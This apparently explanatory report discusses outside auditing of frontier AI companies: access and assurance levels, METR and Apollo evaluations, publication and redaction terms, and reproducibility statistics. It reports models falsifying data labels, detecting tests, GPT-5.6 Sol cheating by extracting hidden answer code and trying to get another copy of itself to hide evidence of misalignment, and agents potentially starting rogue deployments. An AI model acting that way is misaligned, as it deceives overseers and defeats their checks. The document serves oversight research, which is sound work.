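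The security objection is that activations and gradients make it easier to reverse-engineer a model and, in the worst case, to recover its weights. Apollo's brief reply suggests that sensitive evaluations could take place in isolated environments, though researchers still have to work out the details. Companies would also need staff to build such environments and supervise visitors.

The objection is strongest when the evaluator would hold a copy of the weights. The RUSI matrix puts reading weights and reading activations in one category, but the high rating for theft refers mainly to copying the weights. An evaluator who sees selected activations on the company's own servers poses a smaller risk. That risk seems worth taking to check a claim that a model does not deceive anyone, because good behaviour is weak evidence when the model detects that it is being tested. Checking a claim that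 a filter blocks certain requests rarely justifies the risk.

### Four levels of assurance

Access levels describe what a company lets an evaluator see. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident readers can be in an audit's result.

| Level | Time | Typical access and evidence | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with reasoning visible and classifiers on or off; company statements; a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled methods to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; concealment |
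| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Partial access to internals; samples of logs and training data; decision records; interviews across departments | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including internals; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring systems; collusion |
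| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, auditors rely mostly on what the company tells them. They might report finding no evidence of a dangerous ability in three weeks of testing. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. At AAL-3, the company may not pay the auditors. AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the company will cheat if it can, such as rival governments that want to verify an agreement on AI.

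Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4, the two highest levels, could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might become practical in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if major investment began soon.

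The numbers on the access (AL) and assurance (AAL) scales do not correspond. An evaluator with a model's full internals for one week would have AL3 access but could not provide AAL-3 assurance, because a week is too short and the model is only one part of the company. As the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests, an audit's level of assurance depends on what the auditors check.

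Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access close to an employee's. The company says it cannot publish all the information relevant to its safety work, such as details of computing power and training, so it shows what it withholds to evaluators instead. Such access could support an AAL-2 audit if the team uses it to examine decisions and repeat tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that OpenAI's November agreements with four outside assessors provide less than employee-level access.

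### Three days with GPT-6 Astra

Apollo Research's test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Apollo summarised in September 2026, ranks below AAL-1. Apollo looked for deception and sabotage in six simulated settings, using a near-final version of the model. Apollo had three days for the test and could see the model's reasoning on two of them.

Astra falsified data labels in 0.17 percent of runs, compared with 36 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41 to 51 percent of samples, Astra wrote that it might be in a test. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

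The test meets part of the AAL-1 standard because Apollo used its own methods on a model that was not yet public. But it was shorter than AAL-1 audits, which typically take weeks, and Apollo's summary describes no examination of company documents or decisions. More days of the same testing would have helped only partly. To find out whether Astra behaved well because it suspected it was being tested, Apollo would have needed to edit the model's reasoning, as it did with o3, or work with the model's activations.

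### Open weights and closed records

Open weights solve part of the access problem, because outsiders can fine-tune the model and read its activations. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. This gave outsiders something close to AL3 access to the models themselves, but the training data and most of OpenAI's records stayed private.

Once a model's weights are public, the developer cannot withdraw them or control how others retrain the model. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI therefore tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used "malicious fine-tuning" to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with web browsing,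 and on capture-the-flag exercises. The company's safety advisory group concluded that even this version did not reach the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, at which stronger safeguards apply.

METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release. OpenAI gave METR and other reviewers an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the malicious fine-tuning data, and test transcripts. The transcripts and preliminary results came from a different model, o4-mini. The reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions.

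METR's recommendations had to concern catastrophic risks and ways to test for them, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's abilities as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, so it did not cover the danger of, for example, a biology start-up retraining the model extensively and publishing the result.

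METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so its result could decide whether a model counted as High. OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version of the test because the old one had overestimated performance. It also added laboratory procedures with deliberate errors to the training data, so that the simulated attacker would prepare for the test properly.

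OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, and its model card lists which it adopted and which it did not. METR counted eight as implemented, including five of the six urgent ones. It counted the other urgent one, a request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, as partly addressed. OpenAI replied to that request that it decides through a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biological and chemical risks before testing. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it set them.

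An outsider with the weights therefore still cannot check OpenAI's main conclusion. If the outsider fine-tuned the model and it performed dangerously well, that would be strong evidence against the claim that the model is safe to release, but it would not show how far the model exceeded OpenAI's limit. A poor result would add little support for OpenAI's conclusion, because outsiders lack the advanced in-house training methods and data that OpenAI used.

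In its gpt-oss review, METR saw documents that the public could not, and it improved the tests before release, which an audit after release could not have done. The review is at most a partial AAL-1 on Brundage and colleagues' scale, because METR reports no tests of its own on gpt-oss, relied on OpenAI's account of the experiments and never saw the thresholds. Brundage and colleagues mention the review as an early example of outsiders examining a company's risk assessment, but they place a different METR review, of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, among the first AAL-1 audits.

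METR also had to submit its text to OpenAI for approval. It had compared the published paper with the earlier draft to show how OpenAI responded on the thresholds. METR says that OpenAI asked it to remove this comparison, but that its conclusions did not change. The paper's history stayed confidential even though the weights were open to everyone.

### Can auditing methods keep up?

Greater access does not help much if auditors lack good methods for using it. Developers face the same problem even though they have full access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used what it had learned to build new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

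Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing this late could not have caught recent incidents, such as the one involving Hugging Face, because they arose much earlier in development. By the time outsiders test a misaligned model, it could also have corrupted its successor's training.

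Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about models that might try to subvert its control: training did not reward subversion, strong tests found no tendency towards it, no model attempted it during internal use, and the developer would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred. Tests of a finished model mainly provide evidence about its tendencies. To check the other claims, an auditor would need training records, logs of internal use and evidence about how well the developer's monitoring works.

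Models may also answer differently depending on who is testing them. Krywko reports an experiment by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, which gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but answers to people who seemed to work at AI companies tended to be more cautious. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones don't. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

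Chiodo suggests sampling a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Records of real use would allow this, though they contain customers' private conversations. Steinhardt objects that random samples do not let auditors anticipate new problems. An auditor could use samples to check how the model behaves now and deliberate tests to look for dangers that have not yet appeared in use.

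Skilled staff are scarce too. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because auditors cannot examine work that none of them understands. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies change their models and settings so often that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each audit report state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and that a conclusion lapse automatically when those conditions change.

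## Agreeing on independence, redactions and publication

An evaluator who gets deep access to a company usually signs a contract that limits what they may publish. Both sides agree to it before anyone knows what the evaluator will find, so a clause that looks routine at signing can later determine whether the public learns of a problem.

### The terms to settle before work starts

The evaluator and the company need to agree on scope first, because a narrow scope can keep unfavorable findings out of a report even if nothing is redacted. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered only the section on AI automating AI research. Anthropic's argument in that section relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a survey of how staff used its models. The company published only summaries of this evidence, and METR did not judge whether it was right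 to withhold the rest. An evaluator who wants to judge such decisions needs to include that task in the agreement, ideally with a right to widen the scope if something unexpected turns up.

The company normally picks the evaluator. Anthropic says it looks for expertise in testing advanced models and for independence, which in its view rules out holding shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. One of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, fits that rule poorly. In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture announced a multi-year partnership that includes a business group dedicated to Claude and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture therefore earns money when its clients adopt Claude, and a damaging report could cost it business. A separate team inside Accenture might still do honest work, but the evaluation contract should require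 Accenture to disclose the partnership in its reports.

Payment creates a similar problem on a smaller scale, because an evaluator who depends on a company's fees has reason to keep the client happy. METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It accepts large amounts of free tokens, the units in which companies meter and sell the use of their models, and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An evaluator who charges could ask for a fee that is set in advance and payable whatever the findings.

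Other conflicts of interest are harder to write rules for. Evaluators and company staff often come from the same small field and may be friends or former colleagues. METR promises to reduce such conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has funded much work on AI risk. Such ties could bias an evaluator towards alarm as well as leniency.

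Confidentiality clauses also restrict what evaluators say and do outside the final report. In February, METR (2026) described a policy with six levels of secrecy. Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only those evaluating it can see its answers. They may comment on AI companies only from public information, and the policy warns them against betting in prediction markets on matters they may have inside knowledge of. They should avoid confirming that they lack access to something, since that also reveals information. Outside official statements, they should not say that no company has a model close to having a particular ability. METR's staff may therefore be unable to correct a public claim about AI that they know is wrong.

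Companies have reason to ask for such precautions. Attackers stole a METR access key for public models in March 2026 and used it heavily. In May, they probed METR's public systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

### One sentence under four contracts

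The publication clauses matter most, and small differences in their wording have large effects. Suppose an evaluator tests a company's monitoring by having an AI agent attempt ten forbidden actions, then writes, "Monitoring missed four of the ten, because it reads only one log in five."

If the company has a right of approval, it can block the sentence or the whole report, for any reason. If it may redact any non-public information, it can remove both halves of the sentence, because the test result is non-public. The report might then say only that the monitoring has weaknesses. A narrower right, limited to details that would help an attacker, would let the company remove the part about one log in five but not the score of four out of ten.

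A right to disclose redactions lets the evaluator tell readers that the company removed something and whether the conclusion depends on it, though the missing text stays hidden. Without that right, readers of the redacted report might think the evaluator had found nothing more specific.

The contract also needs a deadline for the company's review. Without one, the company can hold the report back until the model has been on sale for months, when the findings are much less useful.

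### From approval to redaction in 2026

Evaluators' rights improved unevenly during 2026. In March, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The first covered the 11 February version, which Anthropic had shared unredacted, and the second covered a revision METR received on 3 March. METR (2026) added an appendix on how the reviews differed. In May, it did the same for the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) had found that the original section did not adequately support its conclusion, and its second review took account of the changes Anthropic planned. Readers could therefore see both the criticism and the response. In the 2025 gpt-oss review, by contrast, OpenAI had asked METR to remove its comparison of two drafts.

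METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot project with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assesses whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's full written reasoning, and much non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the non-public facts that METR could use. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

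The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. But any company could have left the pilot silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. If companies tend to leave when the findings look bad, the published report will make the industry look safer than it is.

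The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced the design of the pilot and the decisions it made during it. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which are among the things customers and regulators most want.

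METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June returned to the older kind of contract. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its text. The two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But it also says OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore advises the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust oversight.

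This right mattered because METR's own measurements were inconclusive. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR got about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted it as success, and 71 hours when it excluded those attempts. It considered none of these figures robust. METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, largely because of the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores were not public, OpenAI could have blocked publication of the evaluation's main reassuring finding.

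The same right would have covered bad news. OpenAI let METR publish that Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same software, and report incidents inside OpenAI in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. OpenAI seems not to have used its contractual power much, but an informal understanding might not hold for the next evaluator or under the next management.

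### The autumn negotiations

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow development and admit outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supported giving evaluators access similar to an employee's, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

Within a week, outside experts replied with an open letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for placing evaluators inside the two companies. The letter's central demand was full access, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR, had already published AEF-1, a minimum standard for evaluators' independence, access and transparency, in December 2025.

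Joint conditions of this kind strengthen an evaluator's position. An evaluator who bargains alone and insists on free publication may lose the work to a more accommodating rival. If most qualified evaluators refuse the same clauses, the company has fewer to choose from, though it could still hire one who never accepted the shared minimum.

Reuters reported on 13 October in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they worried that findings could expose trade secrets. Talks over editorial restrictions had continued into October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts to reports as a way to protect confidential information.

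Anthropic announced its terms for METR two days after the Reuters story and shortly after pledging in a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI followed in November with the agreements it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

| Term | Anthropic and METR, October | Anthropic and its other evaluators, October | OpenAI and its assessors, November |
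|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff | SecureBio and Accenture; early talks with Hugging Face and others | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Close to an employee's | Less than METR's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | More limited rights; Anthropic approves new evaluators' reports | Assessors publish independently |
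| Company's control over the text | Can require narrow redactions | Approval, at least for new evaluators | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

METR has the strongest position of any evaluator in the table, but only at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees also received company equipment and workspace. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and Accenture do not have the same freedom to publish as METR, though someone who reads that Anthropic has "independent evaluators" could easily assume they do. Readers therefore need to know which evaluator wrote a report before judging how freely it could write.

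OpenAI's arrangement divides the work among four organisations, so each can specialise and they can check one another where their scopes overlap. But OpenAI agrees the scope with each of them separately, so a question that falls between two scopes may go unexamined. Mowshowitz's objection that this is less than employee-level access matters here because someone with an employee's access can follow an unplanned lead. OpenAI's power to ask for delays need not do much harm if assessors can refuse, but it would do more if an assessor hoping for a second contract feels unable to.

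### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best test so far of how such terms work in practice. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any speed-up came from AI doing research work. The second question matters for safety because a company whose AI improves the next AI could keep speeding up until its staff no longer have time to test what they have built.

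The work lasted about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview employees. METR took no payment and called its access to internal data on AI research unprecedented. Anthropic announced employee-like access for six METR staff on 15 October, after most of the 11 weeks had passed.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier at "well-specified tasks", which a program or another model can mark. On benchmarks, Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress in one year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. METR's researchers did not all agree, but most of those who worked on the assessment thought the doubling likely (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

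METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the change. Its best guess was that the use of AI in research explained much of the change, and it found no shortage of computing power or data holding progress back. Anthropic's AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but staff described signs that it might soon be able to.

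METR itself gives two reasons why the estimate could be too high. Progress may have sped up only on tasks that are easy to mark, while messier work improved at the old rate. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the latest year look better. A small error of this kind has a large effect. Suppose a test score rose by 20 points over the first two years and by 20 in the third, doubling the yearly rate from 10 to 20. If the models at the end of the second year were really 5 points better than recorded, the earlier rate was 12.5 points a year and the latest 15, a speed-up of only 1.2-fold.

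METR also compared Anthropic's public and private risk reports. In the public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, so the public sentence was strictly accurate on that indicator. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

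METR considers what this meant for Anthropic's own policy in a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thinks those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That finding depended on material Anthropic had kept private, so an outsider comparing public documents could not have reached it.

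### What the redactions removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from both reports. This right was broader than the word "narrow" in its October announcement suggests. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to hide. The redactions also limited how METR could present more detailed estimates of the speed-up.

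Readers of the assessment can check some of its claims much better than others.

| METR's claim | What a reader can use | What a reader cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark progress about doubled | Published scores of released models | Internal results and more detailed estimates |
| More computing power does not explain it | METR's reasoning, as far as it is public | Anthropic's records of computing power |
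| AI's own work probably explains much of it | METR's description of AI's role | Full interviews and internal data |
| The public August report understated the speed-up | The wording of that report and the figure of 1.97 | The full private report |

The last claim is the easiest to judge. Anyone who trusts METR's calculation can compare "not yet by a factor of 2" with 1.97 and decide whether the phrase was misleading. The claim about computing power is among the hardest to judge, because Anthropic treats its computing and training data as commercially sensitive. Someone who suspects that more computing power caused the speed-up has no good way to check.

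Even if a reader finds the published evidence unconvincing, METR may still be right, because it saw stronger evidence. But METR's access doesn't settle the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together. A trustworthy evaluator could interpret a single clear number on everyone's behalf, but other experts might well reach a different conclusion from ambiguous evidence, and the redactions prevent them from assessing it.

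Before the assessment came out, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, made a related argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because the science of losing control of AI is still young. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standard claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. A financial auditor can state an opinion in a few lines because readers know which rules the accounts must follow, but an AI evaluator has no such rules. Cotra argues that nobody can develop them if outsiders see only an evaluator's judgement and not the evidence behind it.

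### Why companies want secrecy

Anthropic says it withholds some information because it could help people with bad intentions, and some because it is commercially sensitive. The November redactions fall partly under both reasons. A method that speeds up AI research is worth a lot to a competitor, and if faster AI development is dangerous, as Amodei argued in September, spreading the method could also make the world less safe. Outsiders cannot tell which reason led to a particular redaction, and Anthropic may not need to separate the two.

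METR accepts part of the case for secrecy. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR called it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidentally disclosed intellectual property, and said it was valuable for them to be able to share technical details in confidence. Without these protections, companies would show evaluators less. Anthropic would probably not have given METR its private risk report if METR had been free to publish the full text, and the public would then not know about the 1.97 figure.

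This argument supports removing technical details. It gives much less support to letting a company control the conclusions, and none to letting it leave an assessment without public notice. Saying that a company left an assessment early reveals no trade secret, though it may embarrass the company. Risk ratings can also usually be published without the figures behind them, as METR's November reports show.

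A contract could require the company to give a reason for each redaction, chosen from a short agreed list. Readers would then learn whether most of the deletions protected the public from attackers or the company from competitors. A second evaluator, independent of the company, could read the deleted passages and say whether the reasons were genuine. Both steps take time, and the second exposes the secrets to more people.

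### Is METR a meaningful check?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) answers no. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because bank supervisors work for the government and have legal authority, while METR has only the powers that Anthropic chooses to give it.

Gyges is most concerned about personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. METR's policy is to disclose conflicts, which informs readers but does not remove the conflicts. Gyges suggests that METR could hire an accounting firm to review its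 conflicts publicly, which would cost little compared with what is at stake.

The objection about money starts with the free tokens, which are worth a great deal, although Gyges is sure that METR would never resell them. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding back to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI. Coefficient Giving's main donors have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works there and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation from which METR split off, as well as a programme at the think tank RAND that gave METR ten million dollars. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR all along, but admits to having no proof.

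METR's ban on donations from employees of frontier companies does not cover investors or foundations that investors fund. But METR names a wide range of donors, including foundations with no obvious stake in Anthropic, so no single donor is likely to control it. The tokens that companies supply may be the greater worry, because METR uses them for its everyday research and a company could stop supplying them immediately.

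Gyges's complaint about staffing is hard to dispute. METR told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR's website lists 27 technical staff, which is more than Gyges seems to have had in mind, but they also do research and work with other companies. Six people can examine a few important questions well but cannot follow everything Anthropic does. A careful assessment of research speed alone took about 11 weeks. Accenture could supply far more people, but it has the commercial ties that METR avoids. Companies and evaluators have yet to find an organisation with a large staff, deep expertise and no stake in the result.

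METR's November reports came out after Gyges's essay and are evidence against part of it. METR said publicly that Anthropic had understated how fast its AI was accelerating research and might have crossed its own warning threshold. That month, Anthropic was planning to go public in what could have been the largest stock offering ever. An evaluator that wanted to protect its friends would have had an easy excuse to wait or soften its language.

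But the same reports support Gyges's argument about power. Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see, and METR could not make the company raise its safeguards or correct the August report. METR can't stop a release, but it can inform outsiders, who may then put pressure on Anthropic. METR made a similar point about oversight in its warning about the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation.

Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges ranks this objection last, but it may be the most important, because it would apply equally to an evaluator with no friends at the company and no need for its tokens. An evaluator that expects to return next year has a reason to choose which disputes to pursue, as METR admits it did in the spring pilot. A contract could reduce this pressure with a fixed term, a notice period, and a right to finish and publish work already under way. It could also let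 the evaluator announce that the company had ended its access, so that the company could not quietly end an awkward inquiry.

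## Making results reproducible or checkable without disclosure

Readers of METR's redacted reports have to trust its interpretation of evidence they cannot see. They would depend less on METR if a second tester could reproduce the key results, or if a technical method let outsiders check a result without seeing the model. Both testers can run free software such as Inspect, but they also need to use the same model under the same conditions and score the answers the same way.

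### What a second tester needs

A second tester needs a record of everything that could have affected the first result.

| Item | What to record | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact identifier, date, and whether it was an early or final version | The testers examine different models with the same name |
| System prompt | Full text of the model's standing instructions | The model refuses in one test and answers in the other |
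| Tools and filters | Available tools, time and token limits, and which safeguards were on | A blocked answer looks like a lack of ability |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, and the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words | One tester gets more varied or less careful answers |
| Test items | The exact questions, with a checksum of the file | The second test is easier or harder |
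| Grader | The marking scheme and, if a model does the marking, its version and instructions | The same answer gets different marks |
| Number of runs | Attempts per question, and whether the score is an average or the best attempt | A lucky run passes for a typical one |
| Logs | Every prompt, answer, tool call and mark | Nobody can find out why two results differ |

A difference in one row can change the conclusion. For instance, the time horizon METR reported for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a similar case with a virology test. OpenAI used a format with one correct option per question, and its models o1 and o3 both scored 59 percent. When SecureBio, which wrote the test, later required both models to pick out every correct option, the newer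 o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35.

Public test code covers several rows of the table because it specifies how to word each question and extract the answer, and it can log every step. When outside assessors repeat a documented procedure, they sometimes find errors in the original tests, or that small changes to a prompt have a surprisingly large effect, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Repeating everything takes a lot of resources, so assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

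Logs are useful even when nobody can rerun the test. OpenAI had outsiders review its methods and logs for gpt-oss, arguing that few organisations outside the big AI companies could have repeated the training. But an evaluator may not be allowed to share logs. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) classify the outputs of an unreleased model as confidential, so the evaluator needs OpenAI's written approval to publish them.

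### When a hosted model changes or disappears

Public test code is little help if the company has changed the model since the first test. The UK AI Security Institute tested two versions of Mythos Preview that had the same name and got different results, though part of the difference could be chance because each version had only ten attempts.

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. In the first draft of their paper, they tested only prime numbers, and the score fell from 98 percent in March to 2 percent in June. A model that had merely switched its usual answer from yes to no would have produced the same fall, so the test showed a real change in the model's answers but could not show whether it had lost any ability. When they included numbers that were not prime, the March version got 84 percent right and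 the June version 51 percent.

Some companies let customers request a dated version of a model, which makes comparison easier, but customers still cannot see what is actually running. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money unnoticed, such as sending some requests to a smaller model, storing the weights less precisely, reducing reasoning time, or reusing an old answer to a similar question. If the provider does this only occasionally, customers cannot detect it from the output text alone.

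Once a company retires a model, outsiders may be unable to repeat tests of it. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a model for writing code. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan counted about a hundred academic papers that had used it. After protests, OpenAI kept Codex available to researchers who applied. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models it uses heavily in-house, for as long as the company exists. That promise makes later tests possible but gives outsiders no right to run them. An audit contract could therefore require the company to keep the tested version working for an agreed period, with its original instructions and filters.

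An unchanged model can give different answers to the same question, even at a temperature of zero, a setting testers often use that makes the model always pick the most probable next word. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one request to an open model 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers.

Rounding caused the variation. The number of requests a server processes together can affect the order in which its chips add numbers. The chips round as they go, so a different order can give a slightly different total, which can change the model's choice when two words are almost equally probable. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that one changed choice alters everything the model writes afterwards. The Thinking Machines team got 1,000 identical answers after rewriting the operations, though the model then ran more slowly. An outside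 tester cannot make a company do this on its own servers. Two testers should therefore compare how often the model fails rather than whether its answers match word for word.

### Do failure rates of 2 and 5 percent conflict?

Suppose a company reports that its model failed in 10 of 500 trials (2 percent), and an outsider limited to 100 trials finds 5 failures (5 percent). The company might appear to have understated the danger.

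A 95 percent confidence interval shows which true failure rates are reasonably compatible with a result. For x failures in n trials, with p = x/n and z = 1.96, the limits of the Wilson interval are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The company's interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.6 percent and the outsider's from about 2.2 to 11.2 percent, so a true rate of 3 percent would fit both results. If the two true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time, which is above the 5 percent threshold statisticians usually use for significance. The results therefore do not clearly conflict, but they are weak evidence that the company is right.

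Larger samples could settle the matter. Researchers commonly aim for 80 percent power, which means that a test would detect a real difference four times out of five. To tell 2 percent from 5 percent with this power, each side needs roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 − 0.02)² ≈ 585 trials

The company's 500 trials are close to the number needed, but the outsider has only about a sixth of that number. With that quota, the outsider would probably not have detected a difference even if the true rates were 5 percent in one test and 2 percent in the other. An evaluator should calculate how many trials are needed before agreeing to a quota.

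A test without failures also leaves some doubt. A model that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance (0.99^300) of getting through 300 trials without failing, so that result is still compatible with a true failure rate near 1 percent. At that rate, a product that handles a million such requests a day would fail on about 10,000 of them.

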